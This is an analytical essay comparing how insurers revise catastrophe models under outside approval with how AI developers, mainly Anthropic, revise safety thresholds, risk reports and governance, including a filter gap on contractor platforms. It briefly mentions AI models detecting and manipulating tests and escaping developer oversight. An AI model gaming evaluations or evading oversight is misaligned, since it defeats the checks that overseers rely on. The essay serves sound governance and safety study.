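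The first row roughly corresponds to detection, the second to decision and the third to implementation, but the boundaries are blurred. In August, Anthropic had detected the acceleration but was unsure of its size, so it spent some of the 88 days measuring it further. It may also have made its determination a few days before disclosing it.

On these dates, 118 days passed between the possible crossing and the disclosure. METR's time horizons were doubling every 3.6 months, so the length of task that the best models could complete would have roughly doubled in that time. If most of the researchers were right and the crossing came after 15 July, the lag was shorter. If the crossing had not yet happened in November, Anthropic acted early, as relying on expectations is meant to ensure.

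Detection looks slower measured from October 2025, when the index began to rise faster. Anthropic took more than a year from then to declare the threshold met. Most of that wait was unavoidable, because evaluators needed results from several models to distinguish a new trend from one good release, and because AI was probably not the main cause of the faster rise at first. The 88 days are harder to excuse, because Anthropic's own central estimate was already close to two when they began.

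### Honest clarification or moving the line

A company invites suspicion if it keeps rewording a threshold as its models get closer to crossing it. Mowshowitz expects that if a model technically crosses a threshold in a way that seems harmless, its developer will change the threshold or find another way to ignore the crossing. He accepts that rules must sometimes become more lenient, but wants a much higher bar for changing them in response to a pending event. Anthropic explains that it was trying to define something new and difficult, and kept finding cases that its wording did not handle.

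The April change looks like an honest clarification. The February text, about compressing two years of progress into one, already pointed to progress rather than productivity, and Anthropic made the correction within six weeks, after readers raised the question. The change still had a practical effect, because under the productivity reading Anthropic might well have crossed the threshold already, given how much code its engineers were producing. Anthropic also described the change inconsistently, calling it minor in its update log but acknowledging "some substantive changes" to the definition in the policy's changelog.

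The July change is more doubtful. Anthropic adopted it on 8 July, a week before the date its August report would cover, when it must already have had much of the evidence. By then the baseline had also changed, from the average pace of 2018 to 2024 to the fastest sustained pace without significant AI help. Suppose the pace of progress had risen from 1 to 1.5 for reasons other than AI, and AI had then raised it to 2. The new pace would be double the old baseline but only a third above the new one. This may be close to what happened, because Anthropic was fairly confident that factors other than AI had caused the speed-up in 2025, while AI had been a key factor in sustaining it.

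The new baseline is well justified because the threshold concerns acceleration caused by AI. If Anthropic meant to avoid meeting the threshold, it gained little, because it declared the threshold met about four months later under the stricter wording. Anthropic should still have applied both wordings to the July evidence and published both results.

The accusation of moving the line fits the February rewrite best. It removed the entry-level test two weeks after Anthropic admitted that it was getting hard to rule out that its models met the test. More importantly, crossing the threshold would no longer require Anthropic to protect against state-level theft. The remaining measures are mostly company plans, such as ambitious security projects, comprehensive logs of AI development and systematic tests of Claude's behaviour. Anthropic had launched the security projects by April.

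The burden of proof had shifted too. The 2025 policy required Anthropic to show that a model was sufficiently far below a threshold, which an estimate of 1.97 against a limit of 2 could hardly have done. The current policy counts the threshold as met "if we determine that" it has been, so the same uncertainty no longer triggers anything. Anthropic's willingness to declare the crossing in November is only modest evidence of good faith, because by then the declaration was much less burdensome than it would have been under the old policy.

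### The evidence outsiders cannot see

Anthropic redacted evidence from METR's second report, including forecasts for future models. The determination rests on such forecasts, so outsiders have little way to judge the reasoning behind it. METR acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal". METR's own view was also limited, because it worked from records and interviews with about 15 employees and did not ask to try the unreleased models.

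Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for the policy at Anthropic, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, according to Brinsa. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could speed up other labs. The second reason deserves weight, because publishing a method for speeding up AI research would add to the danger the threshold is supposed to limit. Mowshowitz would have liked fewer redactions and supports a proposal for Congress to subpoena the full evidence.

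McCandlish's argument applies less well to the forecasts. Anthropic could publish the pace it expects in six months, with a range, without revealing how its researchers plan to achieve it. Competitors would learn little beyond what they could infer from the determination, and outsiders could check the forecast later.

METR's judgment is more credible than Anthropic's alone because METR is funded by donors and takes no payment from the companies it assesses, though they have given it free access to their models. But METR's staff did not all agree on the size of the acceleration, and Anthropic's staff had no consensus on how much of it came from AI, so even people who saw the redacted evidence could interpret it differently.

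### The November training delay

The AI Futures Project changed its forecasts within days of METR's reports. Its most bullish forecaster had given a 50% chance that AI able to replace a company's human researchers would arrive before 2029. On 10 November, Lifland and colleagues wrote that all of them now expected it in 2027, unless developers deliberately slowed down. They based this large revision mainly on one very uncertain estimate, though they also used other evidence.

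In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) took the October prospectus to mean that Anthropic would admit embedded evaluators but otherwise pace its development only if the whole industry did. On 30 November, however, Amodei (2026) announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. He also proposed legislation that would include speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement.

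Amodei stated that no incident had prompted the delay. Nothing in the policy required such a delay, and the threshold may not have prompted it, even though the announcement came 20 days after the disclosure and dealt with the same danger. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. Of these measures, the wait most directly affects the process the threshold describes, in which each model helps build the next. If new models arrived two and a half months apart, as Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 did, the wait would take up nearly a fifth of that time.

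In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), the AI Futures Project estimated that the six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or about 5% to 7% of the delay. A small effect is plausible because Anthropic is continuing smaller-scale research and can use what it learns when the large training run begins. But the estimate covers only timing, and the delay could reduce risk by much more than that suggests if Anthropic uses the six weeks to fix a serious security weakness.

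## Deciding who approves a revision

Anthropic has reworded its automated-research threshold four times in two years without needing outside permission. A Florida insurer can't set prices with a new hurricane model until a state commission accepts it. Outside approval makes it harder for a company to choose a hazard model because it likes the results. But approval takes time, and meanwhile the company may have to keep using a model it knows is wrong.

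### Florida's hurricane commission

Florida's legislature created the Commission on Hurricane Loss Projection Methodology in 1995, three years after Hurricane Andrew. Insurers were using catastrophe models to justify higher prices, and the modelling firms treated the details as trade secrets. State officials could not tell whether a price was excessive without assessing the model behind it. The commission assesses each model once, so that insurers and regulators don't have to argue about it every time an insurer asks to change prices.

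The commission's standards cover meteorology, statistics, damage to buildings, insurance calculations and software. One standard requires modelled losses to fall as construction improves, other things being equal. A team visits each modelling firm and can examine material that the firm won't publish. The team includes an actuary, a statistician, a meteorologist, a structural engineer and a computer scientist. The commission then votes on whether to accept the model, and insurers must use accepted models when they justify their hurricane prices to the state.

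The commission revises its standards every two years. Modelling firms submit their models about a year after a revision, and the visits and votes take several more months. The commission may therefore accept a model about a year and a half after adopting the standards the model meets.

This process kept RMS's five-year hurricane rates out of Florida's price filings. The standards tie storm frequency to the record since 1900, so RMS had to offer the state a version based on long-run rates. The commission's caution now looks right, because landfalls since 2006 fit the lower, long-run rate better. However, the same standards would also have excluded an accurate short-term forecast.

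The commission also couldn't completely shield homeowners from the higher rates. It has no authority over reinsurance, and reinsurers were already using the five-year forecast to set prices. Florida insurers could include the cost of reinsurance in their own prices, so homeowners still paid part of the increase caused by the forecast.

### Major and minor changes under Solvency II

Some European insurers calculate their required capital with their own models. Under Article 115 of the Solvency II directive, the insurer and its supervisor agree in advance on a policy that defines which model changes are major. The insurer can't use a major change until the supervisor approves it, which can take up to six months from a complete application. It can make minor changes without approval but must report them. Changes to the policy itself also need approval, so an insurer can't avoid review by redefining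 "major".

Many minor changes can add up to a major one, and EIOPA, the EU's insurance supervisor, tells insurers in its guidelines to watch the combined effect. Suppose an insurer's policy treats a change as major if it moves required capital by more than 10%. The insurer needs $1,000 million and makes five changes that each cut the requirement by 4%. None is major, but together they reduce the requirement to about $815 million. If all five were mistakes and the insurer released the capital, its chance of ruin would rise from 0.5% to 0.75% on the loss curve used earlier.

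A supervisor also needs to look at changes that cancel out. If one change raises required capital by 12% and another lowers it by 11%, the total barely moves, but either change could be wrong.

The effect of waiting depends on whether the revision raises or lowers the capital needed. If losses are 40% larger under a new model, the insurer can raise extra capital immediately, because the rules allow it to hold more than the minimum. Waiting six months would add about 0.24 percentage points to its chance of ruin. If $850 million would be enough under the new model, the insurer must still hold the other $150 million until the supervisor agrees to the change. At a 10% annual cost of capital, a six-month wait costs it $7.5 million.

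Prior approval therefore slows loosening more than tightening. This is a useful counterweight to companies' habit of adopting lower estimates faster than higher ones.

### Recalibrating the rules for a whole market

Most European insurers use a standard formula rather than their own approved model. EU law sets the formula's catastrophe charges, with separate factors for each country and type of disaster, so an insurer can't update them on its own. EIOPA consulted on new factors in April 2024 and sent its advice to the European Commission in January 2025. The recalibration is part of a wider reform of Solvency II that applies from 30 January 2027, almost three years after the consultation opened.

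The long timetable gives every insurer the same notice and lets outsiders challenge the figures. It can also leave capital too low for a long time. If an insurer held only the minimum capital and its true losses were 40% larger than the old factors implied, the delay would add about 1.3 percentage points to its chance of ruin.

In California, slow approval affected whether people could buy insurance. The state had long required insurers to base the wildfire part of their prices on average losses over at least the previous 20 years, and they could not use a catastrophe model to show that the danger had grown. State Farm, the state's largest home insurer, stopped accepting new homeowners' applications in May 2023, citing wildfire risk among its reasons.

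That September, California's insurance commissioner announced a plan to let insurers use models in return for offering more cover in high-risk areas. The rule took effect around the start of 2025, just before fires destroyed thousands of homes in Los Angeles. State officials finished reviewing the first model, Verisk's wildfire model, in July 2025. Within weeks, they also finished reviewing models from Moody's, which now owns RMS, and from Karen Clark's company.

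The whole process took about 22 months, but the first review took only about seven. California spent most of the time creating a procedure that Florida has had since the 1990s. The delay was also more damaging than a similar one would be under Solvency II, because a European insurer can hold extra capital without permission. A Californian insurer needs approval to charge more, so its quickest way to reduce its risk is to stop selling policies.

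### Who approves changes at AI companies

Under Anthropic's current policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer (the employee in charge of the policy) propose changes. The board approves them in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps choose the company's directors. Anthropic promises to publish each new version by the day it takes effect and to record the differences in a changelog.

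This is stricter than Solvency II in one way, because even small edits to the text go to the board. But no outsider has to agree, and Anthropic doesn't have to give any notice. The Trust must approve any risk report in which marginal risk plays a major part in the decision to go ahead. Since April 2026 it has also been able to order an outside review of a risk report, and must approve the choice of reviewer. Oddly, the board only has to consult the Trust before changing the policy that contains these powers. The Trust's influence over who sits on the board is probably a better protection than its right to be consulted.

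Some changes never go to the board. The Responsible Scaling Officer decides how to interpret the policy, and a new interpretation can move a threshold as much as new wording can. Anthropic's original policy required the board to approve capability tests in advance. The company dropped this requirement in October 2024 because its most accurate tests were changing too often. That is a good reason not to send every new test to the board, but Anthropic has no equivalent of the rule on accumulated minor changes. A series of new tests could gradually make a threshold harder to reach without a board vote.

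The changelog covers the May 2026 change to the novel-weapons threshold in a single clause, which shows why it would help to identify major changes. In August, Anthropic reported that its models may give significant help to relevant threat actors but do not meet the new threshold, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). The old threshold also covered significant help, but only towards a more severe harm, so the models may not have met it either. Still, a change is surely major if it could decide whether current models cross a threshold.

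The changelog is still valuable because it lets outsiders trace how each threshold has changed, but it works less well for commitments that disappear. In 2025, *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* complained that Anthropic had dropped a promise without highlighting the change on its version-history page. Anthropic had promised to define the tests for each safety level by the time it developed models at the level below. The changelog inside the policy does explain why Anthropic dropped the promise. The version-history entry for the same revision mentions a new commitment to reconsider the thresholds, but not the promise it replaced.

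OpenAI and Google DeepMind also decide such questions internally, and neither needs an outside body to agree before it changes a threshold. Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, a Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, the company's leadership decides, and a board committee oversees the decisions. At Google DeepMind, corporate governance bodies decide whether a model's remaining risk is acceptable.

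### What the law requires after a change

Governments have begun to regulate how developers update their frameworks. Developers can follow the EU's voluntary Code of Practice to show that they comply with the AI Act. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and legislators later amended it to follow California's law closely. The RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

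| | When a developer must review its framework | What it must do after a change |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | At least every 12 months, or sooner if it has reason to think the framework is no longer adequate | Record what changed and why, and give the new version to the EU's AI Office within five business days |
| California's SB 53 | At least once a year | Publish the new version and a justification within 30 days of a material change |
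| New York's RAISE Act | At least once a year | The same as in California |

All three let a developer change its framework first and explain afterwards. This avoids the delays that insurers face, but a regulator who thinks a change is unjustified learns of it only after the developer has adopted it. The state laws also let developers judge first which changes are material. Under Solvency II, the supervisor has to agree beforehand to the definition of a material change.

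The Code's early trigger is its most useful feature. METR's time horizons have recently been growing about tenfold a year, so a developer that waited for the annual review could be using a badly outdated threat model.

A developer can also meet its legal duties through a document other than its best-known policy. Williams and Freund note that Anthropic has published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for this purpose. The duty to justify material changes may therefore apply to that framework and not to the Responsible Scaling Policy, which is the one most commentators read.

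### The dispute over the February 2026 rewrite

Critics accuse Anthropic of using its freedom to revise the policy to release itself from an implied commitment to pause if it could not keep risks acceptable. Anthropic published the February 2026 rewrite, which dropped that commitment, on the day it took effect.

Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, argues that Anthropic broke promises that people had relied on, and that this will make coordination harder among AI companies and between companies and governments. Much of his evidence concerns what employees told people about the policy. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, recalls employees telling him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company "to a mast". Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, told a critic that the conditions for a pause were "very clear" and that the critic evidently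 hadn't read the policy. After Anthropic rewrote the policy, Hubinger said he had meant that it made clear where the lines were, not that they would never move.

Hubinger's distinction fits the policy's text, because Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise it. But people who ask when a company would pause want to know what it will do, and a stated threshold doesn't tell them that if the company can change the threshold when it gets there. Mowshowitz adds that people had made career decisions, and decided whether to support Anthropic, partly because of such assurances. It is hard to know how many, because most of the conversations were private.

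Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, defends it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026). He accepts that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself, and says he would have pushed for a much less ambitious first policy if he had known how hard it would be to revise. He thinks it should be "hard to change good policies for bad reasons", but that people had come to treat any loosening as dishonourable.

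Karnofsky's argument rests largely on what he saw at Anthropic. He thinks the old policy worked well when it set an ambitious but achievable target. For example, it led staff in many departments to cooperate on filters that make it hard to get help with biological weapons. The next target was protection against theft by state-backed hackers. The company's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance that models would need this protection within two years. Karnofsky saw no way to provide it that quickly without pausing development, perhaps for years, or restricting it almost as severely.

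He found that this target didn't produce the same urgency. Staff could try long shots that would probably waste effort, or make gradual improvements and hope the deadline came late. He also felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that models were below the threshold. He doesn't think this pressure led Anthropic to make any unreasonable decisions, but he isn't a neutral judge of that.

Karnofsky also argues that a pause by one company would have achieved little because of a "grey zone". A company may be unable to show that a risk is low long before anyone can show that it is high. Nine months after Anthropic applied its ASL-3 safeguards as a precaution, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk from biological weapons was high, despite a large randomised trial. Karnofsky expects that if Anthropic had paused on such evidence, rivals would have seen the pause as an opportunity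 and governments would have seen it as a false alarm.

This is a good argument against promising to pause automatically, but a weaker one against binding commitments in general. Williams and Freund suggest several commitments that would not depend on what rivals do, such as minimum staffing or spending for safety goals, or a board vote before Anthropic releases any model above a certain capability level. They describe these as relatively undemanding, and Anthropic could have adopted them in the same rewrite.

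On whether Anthropic should have kept the old policy, the two sides are closer than the argument suggests. Habryka calls it "obviously unworkable" and thinks that abandoning it was right, but wants Anthropic held accountable for having made the promise. Williams and Freund, who at first disliked the rewrite, compare three options:

- Anthropic could have kept the commitment and actually paused, which they thought it was unlikely to do.
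- It could have kept the commitment and used its escape clause when the time came, which would have tempted it to understate how much risk it was adding.
- It could drop the commitment openly, explain why and publish more about its risks.

They prefer the last option because they think honesty about constraints is better than a commitment the company won't keep. Mowshowitz also gives Anthropic credit for admitting the change early instead of quietly editing the policy just before a release. Williams and Freund still worry that other companies will copy the weaker commitments without the new reports. They add that if the real problem is competition, Anthropic should be pushing harder for regulation than it has.

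Karnofsky had been pressing for the rewrite for about a year, so Anthropic's difficulties with the entry-level research test are unlikely to have been the main cause, even though the rewrite came suspiciously soon after them. He also considered waiting until Anthropic needed its escape clause, but decided against it because staff would have had to work with two incompatible plans and a last-minute change would have sent other companies a worse signal.

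Neither reason explains why Anthropic gave no public notice. It could have published a draft a month earlier and still finished the rewrite long before it needed the escape clause. In a companion post, Mowshowitz says he would accept the word "commitment" without quotation marks if Anthropic could change the promise only through a clear and slower procedure. Such a procedure would let the company correct mistakes while giving people who relied on a promise time to object or make other plans. Insurers that use their own models under Solvency II already follow a stricter version of this.

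Anthropic now publishes a list of safety goals, which it grades itself on but doesn't have to meet, so the new arrangement depends heavily on the embarrassment of missing them. Karnofsky thinks annoyed managers and poor performance reviews will be enough to make staff pursue the goals, though he calls this an open question. By April, Anthropic had met two of them: it had launched its ambitious security projects and completed an internal report on data retention. This is weak evidence that the pressure works, because starting the security projects is much easier than succeeding at them.

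### Correcting an old verdict

A company can also revise its earlier assessments. The February rewrite introduced regular risk reports. Each report must cover noteworthy departures from the safeguards described in the previous one and how they affected the level of risk. In August 2026, this requirement led Anthropic to correct a rating it had published six months earlier.

In February, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) rated the risk from chemical and biological weapons as "very low". The August report raised the rating to "low" because Anthropic had discovered that, from May 2025 to April 2026, the filters that block help with biological weapons did not run on the platforms where contractors rate and test its models. About 50,000 people had access, and they generated roughly 133 million exchanges.

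The Next Web reported that the cause was a software flag intended for internal use. The flag switched off the blocking and the record-keeping that would have drawn attention to suspicious conversations. Outside firms had vetted the contractors, often with checks too weak to exclude even the less sophisticated attackers in Anthropic's threat model. The February report missed all this because it "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface".

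Anthropic then used Claude Sonnet 5 to search everything the contractors had written for harmful biological content. The search flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk, including 757 from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a model misbehave. Staff read the other 62 conversations and a random 30 of the red-teaming ones. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful could have had both harmless and harmful uses.

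This is more reassuring about the 62 conversations than about the 378. Anthropic acknowledged that one of its contractors could probably have hired an attacker as a red-teamer, and that person's conversations would have looked like everyone else's tests. Finding no misuse in a random sample of 30 makes it unlikely that more than about 35 of the 378 were real misuse, but it doesn't rule out a few. A small team could have read the other 348 in a few days at most. The search may also have missed some harmful conversations.

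Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short. It changed the rating anyway and concluded that similar faults were more likely to exist than it had thought. That inference is sound, because finding one serious gap in a place nobody had thought to check is evidence about how thorough the checks were, even if nobody exploited the gap. There had already been another failure on the same platforms, in which a few contractors used a flaw to access models outside their assigned work, including Claude Mythos Preview without the biological filters for about two weeks.

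The August report also raised the rating for misaligned AI in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", as Axios reported, but for a different reason. That rating concerned current models. Anthropic thought its arguments probably still supported "very low", but it had become less certain, and it cited recent incidents in cybersecurity tests. The weapons correction is a more useful example of a look-back because Anthropic identified a specific error in an earlier judgment.

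Readers would learn more from the correction if Anthropic defined its ratings. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic has no strict dividing line between "very low", "low" and "medium", so outsiders can't tell whether the gap doubled Anthropic's estimate of the risk or barely changed it. When RMS lowered its rate of major hurricane landfalls from 0.9 to 0.8 a year, anyone could calculate the difference.

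Anthropic also had Claude Mythos 5 review a draft of part of the August report and gave it access to internal messages, documents and code. The review took 24 minutes and produced three criticisms, including that one section was more reassuring than the full record supported. Anthropic published the criticisms and called them fair, but said it had run out of time to address them fully before publication. A review by a developer's own AI model is no substitute for an independent review, though this model had access to evidence that outsiders lacked.

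Since July, Anthropic has had to share fully unredacted risk reports with at least 200 employees. Previously, it shared them with all staff who had regular clearance. It made the change to protect sensitive information as the company grows, but fewer employees are now guaranteed to see the full evidence. This could make faults like the filter gap harder to catch, because the person most likely to notice a practical fault in one part of the business is someone who works there.

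Outside review has been narrow so far. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) covered only the February report's section on automated research, so it could not have caught the error about weapons. The Long-Term Benefit Trust could have ordered an outside review of the August report but had not done so when Anthropic published it.

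## Judging which insurance lessons apply to AI

Hurricanes are an imperfect guide to AI. They strike regardless of what insurers do, and modellers have more than a century of records. Terrorism and cyberattacks are closer comparisons, because attackers choose their targets and change their methods, and insurers have few very large losses to learn from. Insurers have found both much harder to model than hurricanes.

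Five differences between the two fields affect how well the insurance lessons transfer.

| Difference | Insurance lesson | Effect for AI |
|---|---|---|
| AI developers have few or no records of the worst harms | Check the hazard model against actual losses | Weakened |
| Most of the harm from AI would fall on outsiders | Let someone outside the company approve revisions | Strengthened |
| Developers build the hazard and can train towards the test | Keep the same measure so that results stay comparable | Partly reversed |
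| Nobody can recall released model weights | Tighten limits in stages | Reversed for those models |
| Developers mostly assess themselves | Use a hazard model that someone else built | Strengthened, but harder to follow |

### How insurers withdrew terrorism cover

Before September 2001, US insurers thought terrorism so unlikely that they covered it in ordinary commercial policies without pricing it separately, according to Hillman's 2002 GAO testimony to Congress, *Terrorism Insurance*. The September 11 attacks cost insurers about $59 billion in 2024 dollars. Reinsurers bore about two-thirds of that, according to the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Report on the Effectiveness of the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program* (2026).

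Insurers then went to the opposite extreme and decided that nobody could estimate the frequency or cost of attacks. Reinsurers left first because they didn't need a regulator's permission to change their terms. About 70% of their annual contracts were due to expire on 1 January 2002, according to the Congressional Research Service (2002).

The insurers that sold policies to businesses took longer to exclude terrorism. Most states had to approve any change in cover, and existing policies generally ran until renewal, so an insurer could carry the risk for up to a year after losing its reinsurance. By late February, 45 states had approved a standard exclusion under which insurers would pay nothing for an attack that caused $25 million of damage or 50 serious casualties. Nearly every state still required workers' compensation policies to cover injuries from terrorism.

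These exclusions protected insurers' capital but didn't make an attack less likely or less destructive. They moved the loss to property owners, lenders and employees, and Hillman reported that some large building projects had stalled for lack of cover. The equivalent for an AI developer could be to disclaim liability for misuse in its terms of service, which also just moves the loss, or to block the model from helping with an attack, which reduces the harm if attackers can't bypass the block. Only blocking should count as a safeguard when a developer works out whether it is within its risk tolerance.

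### The government backstop

Congress intervened later in 2002. Insurers now have to offer terrorism cover, and the government shares the cost if an officially certified attack causes more than $200 million of insured losses. Each insurer first pays a deductible equal to 20% of its previous year's premiums in the relevant types of insurance, and the government pays 80% of losses above that. An insurer with $1 billion of such premiums and $700 million of losses would pay the first $200 million and a fifth of the other $500 million, or $300 million in all. The government would pay the remaining $400 million and could later recover some or all of it through a surcharge on commercial policies. The scheme covers at most $100 billion of losses a year.

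Congress meant the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act to last three years but has renewed it four times, and it now runs to the end of 2027. In June 2026 the House of Representatives voted to extend it to 2034 (InsureReinsure, *Congress Moves to Extend the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act Until 2034*, 2026), by 373 to 15 (Snape, *The hidden coverage gaps behind America's terrorism backstop*).

A quarter of a century after the 2001 attacks, insurers still can't tell whether they charge the right price. From 2003 to 2025 they earned about $64 billion in terrorism premiums, close to the cost of one attack on the 2001 scale. That is roughly the expected loss if such attacks come every 23 years, but more than four times the expected loss if they come once a century. This comparison ignores inflation, smaller attacks, insurers' expenses and the government's share. The U.S. Department of the Treasury found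 that models had improved, but that the frequency and severity of attacks were still difficult to estimate because attacks are rare.

Many insurers also still exclude nuclear, biological, chemical and radiological losses, at least in part. Biological and chemical weapons are among the main risks covered by AI companies' frameworks, so insurers have the least experience in the areas where developers most need to learn from it. The backstop isn't an obvious model for AI either, because although it could help to pay victims, it would leave developers with even less of their own money at stake.

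### What cyber insurers learned from small losses

Cyber insurers have plenty of claims, but mostly for small incidents. Ransomware, in which attackers lock a victim's data and demand payment, surged from 2019. Insurers raised prices, became more selective about customers and restricted coverage, and by 2022 they had largely adapted. Even with a steady stream of claims to learn from, this took them about three years, a period in which AI developers now release several generations of models.

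Small claims are a poor guide to catastrophes, so the U.S. Department of the Treasury simulated some with a cyber model, running each scenario 10,000 times. In one, terrorists break into a leading email service, encrypt users' data and demand a ransom. In another, terrorists cancel huge numbers of the digital certificates that websites and company networks use to prove their identity.

| | Email ransomware, 23 small insurers | Cancelled certificates, 13 larger insurers |
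|---|---|---|
| Annual cyber premiums | $338 million | $2,660 million |
| 20-year loss | $52 million | None |
| 1,000-year loss | Over $1,700 million | $13,900 million |

The email attack and the certificate attack both have a 1,000-year loss of about five times annual premiums, but the 20-year loss is 15% of premiums for the email attack and zero for the certificate attack. Two hazards can therefore be about equally bad at the extreme and look very different in ordinary years, so a developer that sees few minor incidents has learned very little about its worst case.

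The certificate scenario also shows how the shape of the loss curve affects a revision. Its 50-year loss is $1.6 billion, and the loss grows almost ninefold as the probability falls by a factor of 20. If an insurer's losses followed that slope, a 40% rise in the frequency of attacks would require about 27% more capital. The hurricane insurer with $1,000 million of capital needed 18% more. These figures come from a single modelling tool, so they don't show how much another model's results would differ. The exercise also ignored policy exclusions that might reduce the payments.

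Because they can't rely on such estimates, insurers also limit what they could lose. All US cyber policies cover at most $1.9 trillion, compared with $159 trillion for the commercial property policies in the terrorism scheme. A cap on payments works even if the insurer has misjudged how often attacks happen. An AI developer can't cap the damage from an attack this way, but it can limit how many people have access to its most dangerous capabilities, which helps only if it screens them well.

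Scenarios without probabilities transfer better to AI. In 2026 the government asked all but the smallest insurers what they would pay if terrorists attacked data centres in Ashburn, Virginia, and disrupted the cloud services that run on them. Their answers came to about $14.6 billion, of which $12.9 billion was for cyber losses. An insurer that considered only damaged buildings would have missed most of the cost, and insurers can find this out without knowing how likely the attack is. A developer can similarly assume that an attacker has its model's help, then work through each step of the attack to find out which safeguards would stop it.

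### Estimating harms that have not happened

Past data can help estimate some AI risks. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) first estimates what the risk would be without language models, using past event rates, case studies and experts, and then estimates how much the models add. This suits cyberattacks, which criminals carried out long before they had AI. It doesn't work the same way for loss of control, in which an AI system escapes its developer's oversight, because that risk has no pre-AI version to measure. Ziosi and colleagues also identify missing historical data as an obstacle to estimating the risk of loss of control.

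A few years without a catastrophe are weak evidence that the risk is low. Even if the chance of a catastrophe were 63% a year, three years would still pass without one about one time in 20. To rule out a yearly chance of 1% or more with the same confidence, a developer would need about 300 years without a catastrophe, and the technology would have to stay the same throughout. Developers should therefore give more weight than an insurer would to scenarios, failed attacks and explicit safety margins, and less to the absence of catastrophes.

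### Who bears the harm and who measures it

An insurer that underestimates hurricanes loses its own capital first. That risk didn't stop insurers from ignoring terrorism before 2001, but it gave them a strong reason to correct the mistake. An AI developer's owners can lose no more than the company is worth, but the harm from its AI could be far larger.

Suppose a company is worth $100 billion and a catastrophe would do $1 trillion of damage. A safeguard costing $2 billion a year would cut the yearly chance of that catastrophe by one percentage point. It would spare society an expected $10 billion of damage a year, but it would spare the owners an expected loss of at most $1 billion, so on financial grounds alone they wouldn't buy it. Lawsuits, reputation and conscience may push them to do more, but a board's risk appetite is a poor guide to how much risk the public should bear. In US aviation,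 as Ziosi and colleagues point out, the regulator sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents.

Self-assessment makes the problem worse. An insurer usually buys its catastrophe model from a firm that doesn't share its profits. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer normally make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate. About once a year, the company also commissions an outside review of whether it followed its procedures, but the reviewers don't check whether the company's conclusions were right.

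Competition between outside assessors wouldn't be enough. When RMS's 2011 hurricane model raised expected losses, some catastrophe bond issuers switched to another modelling firm. A developer that could choose among evaluators would be similarly tempted to switch after an unfavourable result, so someone else should choose the evaluator or at least be able to veto the developer's choice.

### Building the hazard and releasing it

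An insurer can't make hurricanes weaker, so when its hazard model changes, it can only adjust its exposure or its protection. An AI developer can also change the hazard itself, by training a model differently or not training it at all. The developer therefore has more ways to stay within a fixed risk tolerance, and less justification for loosening it.

Insurers benefit from using the same measure for years because they can tell whether the risk has changed. Measuring wind speed doesn't affect the wind, but an AI test becomes less informative if developers train models, even unintentionally, to do well on it or to appear harmless. Anthropic expects that AI may increasingly be able to detect and manipulate tests. A developer should keep some old tests for comparison, but it also needs new ones that nobody has used in training.

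Insurers and AI developers also differ in their ability to withdraw from a risk. The reinsurers who stopped covering terrorism in January 2002 had to wait for their contracts to end. A developer that runs a model on its own computers can restrict it within hours. But if the developer publishes the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), anyone can keep a copy, and the developer can never take back every copy.

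Suppose a model appears to add a 0.1% chance of catastrophe each year, but there is a 10% chance that a year of further research will show the true figure to be 1%. If the developer hosts the model and would withdraw it on learning of the higher figure, the expected risk over ten years is about 1.0%. If it has released the weights and people use them for all ten years, the risk is about 1.9%. To keep the same tolerance, the developer would have to set the limit on estimated risk about half as high for a released model as for a hosted one. A staged response can work for hosted models, but before releasing weights, the developer has to allow for later revisions to the estimate.

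### Marginal risk and the boiling frog

Developers often measure marginal risk, the risk that a model adds to a baseline. Koessler and colleagues think this is usually the right measure for dangers that exist without AI, such as cyberattacks, as long as developers state the increase in absolute terms. A 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks would mean far more deaths than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.

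*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* separates a "pre-AI" baseline, such as the technology of 2023, from a "post-AI" baseline that includes the most dangerous models already available. With a post-AI baseline, each release can raise the level against which developers judge the next one. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, call one possible result a "boiling frog" dynamic, in which each increase in risk looks small and nobody notices the total increase.

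The table shows how much this can matter. The yearly chance of a catastrophe starts at 1%, and every release uses its full allowance.

| Releases | At most 0.1 points above the original 1% | At most 0.1 points above the previous release | At most 10% above the previous release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.1% | 2.0% | 2.6% |
| 20 | 1.1% | 3.0% | 6.7% |
| 30 | 1.1% | 4.0% | 17.4% |

The last column grows exponentially. Raman and colleagues warn that this could happen when developers use existing models as the baseline, and they object especially to judging a company's new open-weights release against its previous one. A forum post, *marginal risk is bs*, adds that a developer can keep each increase small by releasing models in smaller steps. In the table, a developer that released twice as often under either moving baseline would use up the same allowances in half the time.

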